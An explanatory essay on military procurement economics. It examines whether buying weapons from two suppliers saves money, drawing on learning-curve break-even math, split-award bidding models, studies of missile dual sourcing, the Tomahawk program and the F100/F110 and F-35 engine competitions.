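A technical data package can look complete but omit something important, because its writers already know how to make the item. A drawing might give the thickness of a coating but not the oven setting that keeps the coating from cracking. The original company's workers know the setting, so nobody discovers the gap until another factory tries to use the drawing.

Even good drawings may not be enough for a second supplier to make a weapon. In 1985 the Army chose Olin to compete with Honeywell in making 30-millimeter ammunition, and Olin received Honeywell's technical data. Olin decided to make most of the components itself, but only Honeywell made the fuse. Olin did not want to depend on its competitor, so it gave the work to a subcontractor that lacked the necessary expertise. The subcontractor's fuses did not work and it went bankrupt, costing the Army $20 million.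 Buying the fuse from Honeywell would have been safer, but the Army would still have had only one fuse supplier.

A leader can cause similar trouble on purpose. If it teaches the follower well, it loses future orders, which may be worth more than the fee it receives for its engineers' time. When the Navy brought in Hughes as a second source for Raytheon's SLQ-32, an electronic warfare system for ships, each company accused the other of sabotaging the technology transfer. The effort collapsed during the lawsuits that followed. The government could hold back part of a leader's fee until the follower qualifies, but a leader might still prefer to lose the fee and keep the orders.

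Leader-follower can also discourage companies from developing new products. In the 1980s some contractors concluded that they would do better as followers, because the leader bore most of the cost and risk of development. Followers also had little reason to improve a product if they were sure of a profitable share of the orders.

Another common failure is that the government decides not to buy the data rights, years before anybody looks for a second source. Once production has begun, only the developer can sell the data, and it can ask a very high price. The Pentagon's 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* aims to give military mechanics what they need to repair weapons without relying on contractors. But repair data might do little for a second source, because a manual can explain how to replace a fuse without explaining how to make one.

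Finally, a successful transfer is wasted if the orders stop. In the 1980s the Navy gave Pratt & Whitney the technical data for the F404, General Electric's engine for the F/A-18 fighter, and paid it $300 million for 215 engines. Several years later the Navy abruptly ended the competition. Most of the money had gone into production facilities at Pratt & Whitney, and General Electric had already given its manufacturing information to a commercial competitor.

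### What a program office decides, and when

The best time to plan for a second source is before the government chooses a developer. While several companies are still competing for the development contract, the program office can ask each of them to price its drawings of the weapon and the rights to manufacture from them. After the award, the winner will have much less reason to offer a good price.

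The office therefore has to decide early whether it wants a second factory or a second design. If it wants a second design, it may not need the original manufacturing drawings. It also needs a realistic forecast of orders over the whole production run, because a second source that makes sense at 1,000 missiles a year may be hopeless at 200.

During development, the office should check that the data it is buying are usable, for example by paying another manufacturer to build a few units from the drawings alone. This will reveal any gaps while the original engineers are still available to fill them and before the government has paid for a second factory.

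Choosing the size of that factory is harder. Suppose the military needs 1,000 missiles a year and the original plant can make all of them. Boger and colleagues point out that a second plant of the same size would leave much of the combined capacity idle. But if the second plant can make only 400, the original supplier faces no competition for the other 600 and can charge more for them. The government often has to pay for at least part of the plant, so it bears the cost if the plant is too large or too small.

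The office needs to exclude the original supplier from part of an order only after that, so that the newcomer can make enough missiles to qualify and gain experience. Once both companies have qualified, the office has to set the first split. Each company needs a minimum sustaining quantity, the smallest order that will keep its production line going. If this is 200 missiles each, they can compete for only 600 of the 1,000 ordered each year, and for none if annual orders fall to 400.

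A small first share also means the newcomer gains experience more slowly. At 200 missiles a year, it would take five years to make its first thousand. At 400 a year it would take two and a half, but the military would buy twice as many missiles each year from the newcomer, whose missiles cost more to make at first.

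## Does buying from two suppliers save money?

Buying from two suppliers saves money only if competition lowers prices enough to cover the cost of setting up the second supplier and the higher unit costs of splitting the order.

### The break-even rule

Suppose each doubling of a company's output multiplies its unit cost by *s*, which is 0.85 on an 85 percent learning curve. On that curve, a single supplier's 200th missile costs 85 percent as much as its 100th. If two companies split the order evenly and learn nothing from each other, the 200th missile built is only one company's 100th, so it costs as much as the single supplier's 100th. The same holds throughout the production run, so splitting the order multiplies total production cost by about 1/*s*, an increase of about 18 percent on an 85 percent curve.

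Now let *f* be the cost of setting up the second supplier, as a share of what a sole supplier would have charged in total. If competition cuts the price of production by a fraction *x*, the government breaks even or better when

$$\frac{1-x}{s} + f \le 1, \quad \text{so} \quad x \ge 1 - s(1-f).$$

For example, suppose a sole supplier would charge $1 billion and setting up a second supplier would cost $20 million, or 2 percent of that. Splitting the order raises the cost of production to $1,176 million. To break even, the government must pay the two suppliers no more than $980 million for production, so competition has to cut the $1,176 million by about 17 percent.

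| Learning curve | Cost added by an even split | Saving needed if set-up costs 2% | Saving needed if set-up costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.0% | 21.6% | 28.0% |
| 85% | 17.6% | 16.7% | 23.5% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 19.0% |

The table uses the range of learning curves that Harrison (2012) considers reasonable in *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*. Splitting an order costs less when production is automated, because there is less room for learning.

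This rule can overstate the loss from splitting an order. Some learning can pass between suppliers, especially when the developer teaches the newcomer. If each company learned as much from its rival's missiles as from its own, splitting the order would lose no learning. Johnstone (2022) treats the size of this transfer as a challenge for conventional learning-curve theory. An uneven split also loses less learning than an even one. If one company always made 80 percent of the missiles, splitting the order would add about 13 percent to the cost on an 85 percent learning curve.

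Other costs make the break-even point harder to reach. *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a 1990 study by Birkler and Large for the research institute RAND, lists overhead at two plants, lower production rates and smaller discounts on materials. It adds that some of these costs may not be extra, because even a sole supplier will need another plant if the military wants more missiles than one plant can make.

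A saving of 17 percent can't come from profit alone. A sole supplier that adds 10 percent profit to its costs would lower its price by only 9 percent if it gave up all of that profit. The rest has to come from making the missile more cheaply, which a company may well be able to do. At one factory that Birkler and Large visited in 1986, a program without competition had 30 support engineers, while a comparable program with competition had three.

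### Bidding for a guaranteed share

The rule doesn't explain why a supplier would offer a lower price. In a split award the loser still gets an order, which can make losing quite attractive.

Suppose two companies can each make a missile for $1 million, and the government will pay at most $1.5 million. It wants 1,000 missiles, 600 from the lower bidder and 400 from the other, and pays each company what it bid. A company that bids $1.5 million is sure of selling at least 400 missiles and making $200 million. Winning the larger share is worth more than this only if the company earns at least $333,000 on each of the 600 missiles, so neither company will bid below about $1.33 million. In general:

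lowest bid worth making = unit cost + (smaller share ÷ larger share) × (maximum price − unit cost)

With an 80/20 split, the lowest bid worth making falls to $1.125 million, but with a 50/50 split neither company has any reason to bid below $1.5 million. Guaranteeing a larger minimum share does more to keep the loser in business but weakens price competition.

Boger and colleagues found this kind of bidding in a real weapons program, which they did not name. Each year the contractor quoted a unit price for every possible share of the order, from 20 to 80 percent. Its price for the guaranteed 20 percent was far above what its earlier costs would justify. It also raised its unit price for the 70 and 80 percent shares, where larger volume should have made each unit cheaper. Its prices were higher in the second year than in the first, even after adjustment for inflation. A single case can't show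 how common such bidding was. The government was in a weak position to prevent it, because it had given up much of its power to check the contractor's costs in return for competitive bids.

Companies can also keep prices high without a guaranteed share. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) studies auctions in which the companies know each other's costs and the buyer sees the bids before deciding whether to split the order. Suppose either company can make the whole order for $100 million or half of it for $45 million, perhaps because the whole order would require overtime. Each asks $55 million for half and $110 million for the whole, so the buyer pays $110 million either way. A company that charged slightly less than $110 million to win the whole order would make slightly less than the $10 million it makes on half. If the buyer had refused to consider a split,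 competition would have pushed the price down to $100 million.

The companies in this example never communicate, but the result looks much like collusion. The split is also efficient, since making two halves costs only $90 million. Anton and Yao add that the buyer may still prefer to allow splits because they affect investment before the auction. In the example, both companies can expect a profit, so both have a reason to invest. Their later paper, *Coordination in split award auctions* (1992), points out that either company can veto a split by asking a very high price for its part, so a split requires both to cooperate.

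If learning is strong in this example, splitting the order raises the total cost. On an 85 percent curve, if the whole order costs $100 million, each half costs about $59 million, or $118 million for both, and the companies can't profitably offer a split that beats the price of the whole order. *Split-award procurement auctions with uncertain scale economies* (2009) similarly finds that bidding produces a split only when a split minimizes total cost. A government that wants two suppliers anyway has to guarantee each of them a share, which brings back the inflated bids.

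Another difficulty is that the developer knows its own costs and the government doesn't. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a developer that makes the first units and then bids against a second source for the rest. In the model, the government's best contract commits it to stop production if the developer reports high costs, and to buy an alternative weapon that costs even more.

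Threatening to buy fewer missiles if the developer claims a high cost can save the government money, though it sounds wasteful. Suppose the developer can make 100 missiles for $80,000 each but claims they cost $110,000. If the government believes it and buys all 100 at that price, the developer makes a profit of $3 million. If the government would buy only 40 at that price, the developer would make only $1.2 million from the false claim. It would do just as well by admitting its true cost and selling all 100 for $92,000 each. The drawback is that if the missiles really do cost $110,000, the government has to carry out its threat and pay more for something else.

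Michael Riordan and David Sappington, in *Second Sourcing* (1989), weighed the savings from a second supplier against the developer's weaker incentive to innovate. If a developer expects to make $100 million in profit from production but has a 40 percent chance of losing it to a rival, its expected profit is only $60 million, so it will no longer be willing to spend $70 million on development. In their model, the weaker incentive often outweighs what the government saves on production.

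### A model in which splitting loses

Harrison, then an analyst at CSBA, combined learning and bidding in a single pricing model. In the model, the military buys 100 units of a weapon. The first unit costs $1,000 to make, the learning curve is 85 percent, and each company spends $2,000 on development. Companies can bid at anything from a 10 percent loss to a 10 percent profit. Harrison's software checked every combination of bids and removed those that no profit-maximizing company would make.

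| How the military buys | Total cost to the government |
|---|---|
| One supplier, no competition | $46,372 to $50,809 |
| Two developers, winner takes all production | $48,371 to $52,808 |
| Two suppliers, 60/40 split | $59,005 to $64,506 |
| Two suppliers, 80/20 split | $55,430 to $75,183 |

At its cheapest, the 60/40 split costs about $12,600 more than the cheapest sole-source purchase. In Harrison's formulas, lost learning accounts for about $7,600 of the difference and the second development contract for $2,000. The remaining $3,000 is profit for the winner, because neither company would bid less than the average cost of making the smaller share.

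Holding several rounds of bidding helps less than one might expect. With three rounds and an 80/20 split, the companies compete only in the first. The winner gains so much experience that the loser can't catch up, so the loser asks the highest possible price for its small share. The winner expects this and raises its own price too. Harrison found that the government could do better by making the final round winner-take-all, especially if that round included most of the units, but this would leave the government with one supplier.

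The model's most important assumption is that a company learns at the same rate with or without a competitor, so competition can reduce the supplier's profit but not its costs. Since the sole supplier's profit is at most 10 percent, a split that adds about 17 percent to production costs has almost no chance of saving money. Harrison acknowledges that competition might speed up learning and that the model could allow for this. The model also leaves out the overhead of running two plants, which would make splitting look even worse. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* uses a different model, with two periods, learning and entry costs, and finds that buying from two suppliers reduces the expected total cost in some cases.

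The theory therefore leaves a factual question: how much do companies cut their costs when they have a rival?

### Where the 25 percent came from

In 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a congressional committee that the GAO had evidence that the Pentagon saved 25 percent or more when it introduced competition for an item it had previously bought from one supplier. Boger and colleagues found that officials were still quoting this figure more than 20 years later. But the government could introduce competition without keeping two suppliers, by holding one auction and giving the whole order to the lowest bidder.

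*Competition in Defense Acquisitions* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Arendt, 2009) lists 13 findings from 1964 to 1979, including McNamara's statement, with savings of between 12 and 52 percent. It describes these as net savings, but *A Review of the Literature* (Washington, 1997) found that several of the same studies left out the costs of competition. A study that leaves out the costs of tooling, qualification and running the contest can show a large saving on a program that lost money.

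The early studies also dealt mostly with small items. Washington cites a review of two of them in which 48 of the 55 items were not major systems and cost between $4,100 and $8,400 each in 1980 dollars. A company that makes electronic components can probably learn to make another one fairly cheaply, but learning to make a guided missile is not cheap.

The GAO itself later became much less confident. *Cost Effectiveness of Dual Sourcing for Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984) studied purchases by the Pentagon and six civil agencies in fiscal year 1981. About 5 percent of the Pentagon contract actions involved two suppliers making the same product at the same time. All of these were for components or subsystems, and their main purpose was to be ready for war, not to save money. Nobody had done cost-benefit analyses, so the GAO could not say whether the practice was worth its cost.

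In the review, Washington concluded that competition probably saves some money on average, but far less than 25 percent. The review's most relevant estimate, for large Navy weapons in the 1980s, put savings at 14 percent and the cost of starting up the second supplier at 2.4 percent of total program costs. The 14 percent does not account for all the costs of competition.

### Why studies of the same missile disagree

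Washington also compared what different studies had concluded about the same weapons:

| Missile | Least favorable estimate | Most favorable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TOW (anti-tank) | 9% saving | 48% saving |
| Bullpup (air-to-ground) | 14% saving | 46% saving |
| Shillelagh (anti-tank) | 8% loss | 9% saving |
| Sparrow 7F (air-to-air) | 25% loss | 14% saving |
| Sidewinder 9D/G (air-to-air) | 71% loss | 1% saving |

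These differences are possible because analysts have to estimate the sole-source price. They usually fit a learning curve to the prices from before the competition and extend it to the end of the production run. They may have only two or three early prices, and a small change in the curve's slope makes a large difference to the estimated price after several thousand missiles.

The state of the industry can also affect the result. Boger and colleagues examined seven weapons for which they had verifiable data:

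| Weapon | Years with two suppliers | Saving or loss | Share of aerospace capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOW missile | 1971–75 | 26% saving | 64% |
| Rockeye bomb | 1972–73 | 26% saving | 71% |
| Bullpup missile | 1961–64 | 19% saving | 76% |
| Sparrow 7F missile | 1977–80 | 25% loss | 82% |
| Sidewinder 9D/G missile | 1963–71 | 71% loss | 82% |
| Shillelagh missile | 1968–69 | 5% loss | 87% |
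| MK-46 torpedo | 1966–69 | 31% loss | 92% |

All three programs that saved money had two suppliers when the industry was using less than 80 percent of its capacity, and all four that lost money had two suppliers when it was busier. Boger and colleagues explain this with the example of a company that is unsure of its costs. If it is short of work, it may base its bid on a cost of $98,000, which it has an even chance of achieving, and add a 10 percent profit to bid $107,800. If it has plenty of other work, it may want to be 75 percent sure of covering its costs, so it assumes a cost of $110,000 and bids $121,000.

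This pattern rests on only seven programs, and the comparison may overstate the losses from competition in busy years. Three of the four losses came during the Vietnam War, when a sole supplier would probably have raised its prices too. A learning curve based on earlier, less busy years would not account for that increase, so the analyst would wrongly attribute it to competition.

Production rates cause a similar problem. A plant that makes more missiles a year can usually make each one for less, because it spreads its fixed costs over more of them. If annual orders rise just as a second supplier enters, analysts may credit competition with savings that came from higher volume. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a Virginia Tech thesis, examined four missile programs with competing suppliers and found losses in all four. Production rates explained much of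 the difference between the contractors' prices, and the estimated savings depended on how strongly each contractor's price responded to higher output. These results are useful evidence against the early studies, but they aren't conclusive either, because they also rely on an estimate of the sole-source price.

Another problem is that the Pentagon did not choose programs for second sourcing at random. A simple comparison would make second sources look worse than they were if the Pentagon picked weapons whose suppliers were already doing badly, and better if it picked those with the largest orders.

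The economist Thomas Lyon tried to deal with this statistically in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000), using data on 14 missile systems with an average of 12.5 years of production each. For missiles with simple guidance systems, a second supplier had no significant effect. For complex missiles, it made costs fall faster with experience but interfered with economies of scale. On balance, unit costs for the average complex missile were lower by the seventh year of dual sourcing. Lyon left open whether the savings covered the cost of transferring the technology.

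This result contradicts Pentagon policy at the time, which favored competition, especially for simple technologies. One possible explanation is that companies making a simple product can estimate each other's costs fairly well, which makes it easier to keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

In *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, Lyon (2006) found that the Pentagon tended to bring in a second supplier after quality problems, not after a failure to cut costs. After correcting for how the programs were selected, Lyon found that dual sourcing lowered costs significantly. Gansler and colleagues put the saving on 14 missile programs at about 20 percent after subtracting the added costs of a second source, but they were summarizing Lyon's study, so their figure is not independent evidence. Still, Lyon's is the best-designed of these studies because it follows the same missiles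 over many years and addresses the selection problem directly.

Gansler and colleagues also cite a 2001 Pentagon analysis of cost overruns caused by mistakes such as poor planning or technical problems. These mistakes raised procurement costs above the original estimates by 4 percent in six programs with two suppliers and by 15 percent in 19 programs without a second supplier. This is weaker evidence of a saving, because all six dual-source programs were missiles and a program can stay close to its estimate without getting a low price.

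### The Tomahawk

The Tomahawk cruise missile is probably the best-documented success. General Dynamics originally built the airframe and McDonnell Douglas the guidance system. The program office wanted one company to guarantee the whole missile, but General Dynamics would not guarantee its partner's guidance system. The office therefore had the companies exchange technology so that each could build and guarantee complete missiles.

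They agreed partly because the office told them it could give the work to another company, since neither owned the rights to important parts of its own product. In January 1982 the Pentagon authorized the office to negotiate the contracts. Each company would get at least 30 percent of every year's order, and they would compete for the remaining 40 percent. If the technology transfer stayed on schedule, each would instead be guaranteed 40 percent in the first two years. A company that fell behind would risk losing business and some of its progress payments.

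The Navy refused to pay for the set-up, so the companies bought the tooling themselves and recovered the cost gradually through the price of the missiles. The program office thought the companies would spend their own money more carefully than the government's. Birkler and Large put the cost of bringing in a second producer at less than 2 percent of the projected cost of making more than 4,000 missiles.

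Neither company was ready to compete in fiscal year 1984, so competition began a year late. The prices below are in 1985 dollars and exclude equipment that the government supplied.

| Fiscal year | Missiles from General Dynamics | Missiles from McDonnell Douglas | Average price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 180 | 120 | 1.04 |
| 1986 | 206 | 139 | 0.96 |
| 1987 | 160 | 240 | 0.70 |
| 1988 | 332 | 143 | 0.59 |
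| 1989 | 99 | 231 | 0.56 |

For two years, General Dynamics won the larger share each time and hardly lowered its prices. By the end of fiscal year 1986, the government had lost about $70 million by having two suppliers. Then McDonnell Douglas bid about 15 percent less than General Dynamics and won the larger share. General Dynamics responded by cutting its airframe price by 35 percent and won it back. The next year McDonnell Douglas cut its own price by about 40 percent and won again.

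The average price fell by 46 percent between 1985 and 1989. A sole supplier on the program office's projected learning curve would have lowered its price by only about a fifth over the same years. The companies competed hard despite their guaranteed shares, although they didn't start until the third year.

The program office had expected to break even after 500 to 600 missiles, but it actually took about 1,400. The total saving depends on who estimated it. General Dynamics, which would have preferred to be the only supplier, put it at $433 million. The program office's estimate was $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. A Navy cost center calculated in 1989 that competition would save $630 million through fiscal year 1994, in the prices of each year. After adjustment for inflation this was $550 million in 1989 dollars, and it fell to $270 million after discounting, which gives less weight to later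 savings because the government had to spend money earlier to get them. (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis (2011), in *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs*, treat the $630 million as 1982 dollars and convert it to $1.4 billion in 2010 dollars, which is too high.)

Much of the disagreement is about the slope of the learning curve that a sole supplier would have followed. The program office assumed a slope of 87.1 percent, based on the first two production lots. Using all four lots from before the competition gives 86.1 percent, which reduces the estimated saving by about $500 million.

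Even 86.1 percent may be too pessimistic. In a sample of six other missiles with one supplier, most had curves of 85 percent or steeper. Boeing was the only maker of a similar air-launched cruise missile, and its 1,600th unit cost 15 percent as much as its first. For the Tomahawk, the figure was 23 percent. A McDonnell Douglas executive objected that the Tomahawk was more complex and came in more versions. Boeing had also won its first orders in competition with General Dynamics, so its low prices suggest that competition before production can have some of the same effect as buying from two suppliers.

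General Dynamics argued that the government could have had the low prices without the second factory. In 1985 it had offered fixed prices for three years in exchange for the whole order, and it calculated that this would have saved $189 million. The program office accepted the calculation but replied that General Dynamics had made the offer while facing a competitor. After three years, no competitor would have been left to keep the price down. General Dynamics' bid for 1988 supports the program office's view, because it was well below the price the company had projected as sole supplier.

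Gansler and colleagues report that competition also raised the Tomahawk's reliability from about 80 percent to 97 percent. If reliability here means the chance that a missile works, the improvement could be worth as much as the lower price. To get 3,200 working missiles, the Navy would need 4,000 at 80 percent reliability but only about 3,300 at 97 percent.

It is less clear whether competition caused the improvement. The figure does not appear in Birkler and Large's much more detailed study, and missiles often become more reliable as their makers correct early faults. The arrangement also required each company to guarantee the whole missile, which might have improved reliability even without a rival. Washington cites a 1990 study of spare parts that found no significant change in quality when the military switched from a sole supplier to competition, though that result may not apply to missiles.

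Birkler and Large concluded that the Tomahawk saving was real but that other programs should not count on saving money. The Tomahawk had a cheap second source, large annual orders and an energetic program office. General Dynamics had also projected an unusually flat learning curve of 91.6 percent, which was not hard to beat.

### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

In the 1980s, Congress required the defense secretary to do one of two things before full-scale development of a major weapon could begin: submit a plan for at least two production sources, or certify that the military would not buy enough to justify them. Under Dick Cheney, who became defense secretary in 1989, the Pentagon stopped presuming that a major weapon should have two sources.

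The evidence had become less encouraging by then. Boger and colleagues published their list of gains and losses in 1989, and the RAND study and the Virginia Tech thesis followed in 1990. But the drop in orders that came with the end of the Cold War was probably a stronger reason. Pentagon analysts had warned in 1984 that a second Tomahawk supplier would become less attractive if total orders fell 25 percent below 4,000, or if annual orders fell below 150 for several years.

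Fixed costs explain why volume matters. Suppose a second plant costs $40 million a year to keep open, however many missiles it makes. If the military buys 400 missiles a year at $1 million each, the plant adds 10 percent to the bill. If it buys only 100, the plant adds 40 percent, which is more than competition could plausibly save. The Navy analysts who had estimated savings of 14 percent cautioned that these came from the 1980s buildup and might not continue when orders shrank.

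Companies with idle factories should bid more aggressively, so Boger and colleagues' findings might seem to support competition. That argument was reasonable in the early 1990s, but only for weapons the military was still buying in large numbers. By 1997, Washington was reporting that mergers had left most defense contractors at or near full capacity, so even that advantage had faded.

The timing of the costs also made second suppliers harder to justify. A program office must fund the set-up from the next budget or two, while the savings may take years to arrive and will benefit whoever is in charge by then. The Tomahawk program was still losing money on its second supplier in 1986, more than four years after the Pentagon had approved the arrangement. An official looking for quick savings that year could have made a good case for cancelling the second supplier.

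To keep suppliers competing at lower cost, Boger and colleagues suggested buying major components competitively instead of duplicating a whole production line. RAND came to a similar view of the F-35 fighter in 2001, according to Gansler and colleagues. It estimated that a second production line for the aircraft would cost between $1 billion and $4 billion, and that competition would not fully recover that cost. Electronics looked more promising, because RAND found savings in all ten of the electronics programs it examined that had two or more suppliers, and savings of more than 30 percent in five of them. The Pentagon planned to have two suppliers for the F-35's main electronics, but then decided that it could not afford the initial investment.

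## What changes when the two suppliers have different designs?

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas built the same Tomahawk, so a flaw in the design would have affected both companies' missiles. A second supplier with its own design protects the buyer against that kind of flaw as well as against a strike or fire at one factory. In return, the buyer pays for a second development program, a second stock of spare parts and separate training for mechanics.

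A second design makes it much less likely that the whole fleet will be grounded at once, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose any engine design has a 10 percent chance each year of developing a fault that grounds every aircraft using it. An air force with one design has a 10 percent chance of having its whole fleet grounded. If it splits the fleet evenly between two unrelated designs, that chance falls to 1 percent, but it has an 18 percent chance of having half the fleet grounded. The average loss is 10 percent of the fleet in both cases.

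### The trouble with the F100

The best-known contest between separate designs began with faults in Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine. The Air Force had asked for about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of earlier fighter engines, and Pratt delivered it. The F100 entered service in 1974 in the twin-engine F-15, and the Air Force then chose it for the single-engine F-16.

One fault was the "stall stagnation", in which the airflow through the engine broke down while fuel kept burning. The engine overheated, and the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. An F-15 pilot had a second engine, but an F-16 pilot who could not restart had to make an emergency landing or eject. In early 1976 the F100 stalled about nine times per 1,000 flying hours (Drewes, *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, 1987). Pratt's corrections cut the rate to 4.1 by the end of 1977.

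The turbine blades also cracked, and broken pieces could fly out through the side of the engine. Much of the damage came from temperature changes as pilots moved the throttle. The Air Force had expected an engine to go through 1,765 full-throttle changes in 3,000 hours, but by 1979 it was projecting 10,360 in only 2,000 hours, almost nine times as many per hour. The number rose because the F-15 was so agile that pilots had invented new ways to fly it.

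Pratt and the Air Force disagreed about who should pay for the repairs. Pratt's lawyers pointed out that the engine had passed every test in the contract, so any improvement was extra work. The Air Force thought Pratt cared more about charging for changes than about fixing the engine. Air Force officials once met some of Pratt's engineers at an Atlanta airport hotel without telling the company's top managers.

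Pratt had a reasonable case, because the contract set no standard for wear from throttle changes. But the Air Force could probably have written one. Four months after hiring Pratt, the same Air Force division hired General Electric to develop an engine for the B-1 bomber, and that contract included such a standard.

A second factory making the F100 would not have solved these problems, since its engines would have had the same faults. It might have helped with the next problem, which began in April 1979 with strikes at two of Pratt's suppliers, Ladish (forgings) and Fafnir (bearings). The strikes lasted five months, and at the worst point in 1980 the Air Force was 90 to 100 engines short. Two F-16s in a test program had to take turns using one engine.

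### General Electric returns

General Electric had lost the competitions to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it began using its own money to turn its B-1 engine into a fighter engine, later called the F110. The Navy had not spent the $41 million Congress had given it for a new F-14 engine. In 1979 it let the Air Force have $33 million of that money, most of which went to General Electric.

At first the Air Force wanted only a backup engine. In 1980 the GAO doubted it would get one, because nobody could be sure the new engine would be more reliable, affordable or ready in time. But flight tests in an F-16 went well, and in 1981 President Reagan revived the B-1 bomber, which let General Electric spread its overhead across bomber and fighter engines with the same core.

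The second design was unusually cheap because both companies were adapting engines they already had. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a 1993 RAND study by Camm, attributes much of the program's success to the low technical risk of this approach. Developing a new engine from scratch would cost a government much more.

In December 1982, before the formal contest began, Pratt offered almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with warranties. Pratt had refused such terms in 1977 and 1978, according to Drewes. The threat of a competitor was therefore having an effect before the Air Force had bought any production F110s.

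The Air Force turned the offer down and asked both companies to bid on about 2,000 engines over six years. They had to quote prices for the whole order and for several possible splits. Pratt made a good offer for the whole order. For anything less, its warranty would have cost about three times what the Air Force expected the repairs to cost. Drewes treats this pricing as an attempt to pressure the Air Force into keeping a single supplier. General Electric's warranty became cheaper if the order was split.

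In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt, which newspapers reported as a split of 75 to 25 percent. The Air Force had already ordered another 120 engines from Pratt for that year without competition, so Pratt supplied 160 of the 280 engines, or 57 percent.

Two months later, the GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The GAO still called the decision reasonable because the Air Force expected future savings, more responsive contractors, greater wartime capacity and protection from interruptions in production.

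The two companies competed again every year:

| Fiscal year | General Electric engines | Pratt engines | General Electric's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 1986 | 184 | 159 | 54% |
| 1987 | 205 | 160 | 56% |
| 1988 | 147 | 181 | 45% |
| 1989 | 100 | 159 | 39% |
| 1990 | 39 | 70 | 36% |

Over the six years, General Electric sold 795 engines and Pratt sold 769. The split may have been so even because the companies were closely matched, or because the Air Force was balancing the shares to keep both in business, which it had good reason to do.

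### What the contest achieved

The most common estimate of the saving is $2 billion to $3 billion. Gansler and colleagues trace it to the Air Force program office, which compared 20 years of ownership costs under the new arrangement with the cost of continuing to buy the existing F100 from Pratt alone. The estimate was a forecast, published in 1985, before the first of the new engines reached the field in 1986. It probably also overstated how much competition saved, because the Air Force was already paying Pratt to improve the F100 and would have received a better engine eventually.

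A later estimate of the savings is less believable. Gansler and colleagues reproduce figures from 1988 that add up to $9.55 billion saved on buying engines between 1985 and 1989, and $7.96 billion on operating them. But the Air Force had been paying roughly $3.3 million per engine, so the engines in the table for those years would have cost only about $5 billion at the old price. The yearly savings rise from $1.40 billion to $2.18 billion, so they may be running totals that someone added together by mistake.

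*Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, gives the most careful estimate. It puts the price reduction in two past engine contests at 11 to 18 percent. In one, the F100 competed against the F110, a separate design. In the other, Pratt built the Navy's F404 to General Electric's design. Copying a design may therefore lower prices about as much as developing a separate one, though two cases are too few to be sure.

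The new engines were certainly more reliable:

| Measure | Old F100 | General Electric F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The claim that competition doubled reliability is based on these figures, which Gansler and colleagues take from Camm. The figures compare new engines with an old one, and engineers had learned a great deal in between. Woolsey and colleagues found that the competing engines were no more reliable than the F404 and the TF30, two engines from the same period that had no competitors. They called the evidence on reliability inconclusive and pointed to better testing methods as another cause of the improvement.

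The evidence that competition improved Pratt's conduct is stronger. Before the contest, according to Gansler and colleagues, Pratt wanted $53 million for a warranty. General Electric offered one for about 5 percent of the engines' price, and Pratt then lowered its charge substantially.

### One engine for the F-35

The Pentagon had a chance to repeat the arrangement with the F-35. Both aircraft that competed to become the F-35 used a Pratt engine that later became the F135. Congress began funding an alternative in the 1996 defense bill, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce went on to develop the F136. An F-35 could use either engine.

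Woolsey and colleagues estimated in 2007 that finishing, buying and supporting the F136 would add $8.8 billion to costs through 2065, in 2006 dollars and before any savings from competition. With 2,443 aircraft planned for the American forces, that was about $3.6 million per aircraft. Only about a quarter of the money would be spent from 2008 to 2012, when most of the remaining development would happen. More than half was for operating the engines, because the military would need extra spare parts, software support and engineering staff. Having a second factory make the F135 instead would have avoided most of those operating costs.

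Splitting the fleet would also have slowed the discovery of faults. Woolsey and colleagues expected an engine's reliability to mature after 200,000 flight hours. With two engines sharing the flying, that point would have come in 2017 instead of 2015.

Supporters of the F136 answered that competition would recover the money. Three official studies estimated that competition would have to save 10.3, 18 and 25.6 percent to break even. According to Gansler and colleagues, the estimates differed mainly because the GAO, which had the lowest figure, assumed that competing companies would pay for later improvements themselves.

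The F136 can also be treated as insurance, with a price equal to its extra cost minus the likely savings. In present value, the extra cost was $5.1 billion and the engines would cost about $13 billion. If competition had cut engine prices by 11 to 18 percent, as in the past, it would have saved $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion. The insurance would then have cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, or less if competition also made maintenance cheaper.

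All three studies found that a second engine would probably improve readiness, make the contractors more responsive and strengthen the industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics*. But David Ahern, a Pentagon acquisition official, told Congress that the F135 was mature and the Pentagon had other needs. Loren Thompson, a defense analyst, argued in the same magazine that four of five independent studies found the savings unlikely to cover the cost.

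The Pentagon repeatedly left the F136 out of its budget requests, but Congress kept restoring its funding. In February 2011 the House voted to end the funding, and the Pentagon cancelled the program that year. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, in the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*, reports that many officials thought short-term budget pressure had mattered more than the long-term benefits.

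### How much a grounding stops

Because the F-35 depends on one engine design, a suspected flaw in that engine can ground the whole fleet. This happened in February 2013, when an inspector found a cracked turbine blade in one test aircraft and the Pentagon grounded all 51 F-35s, according to The Fiscal Times' *Pentagon Grounds All F-35 Fighter Planes* (2013). Engineers found no other cracks and decided that the engine didn't need a redesign, a program official told DVIDS, a military news service.

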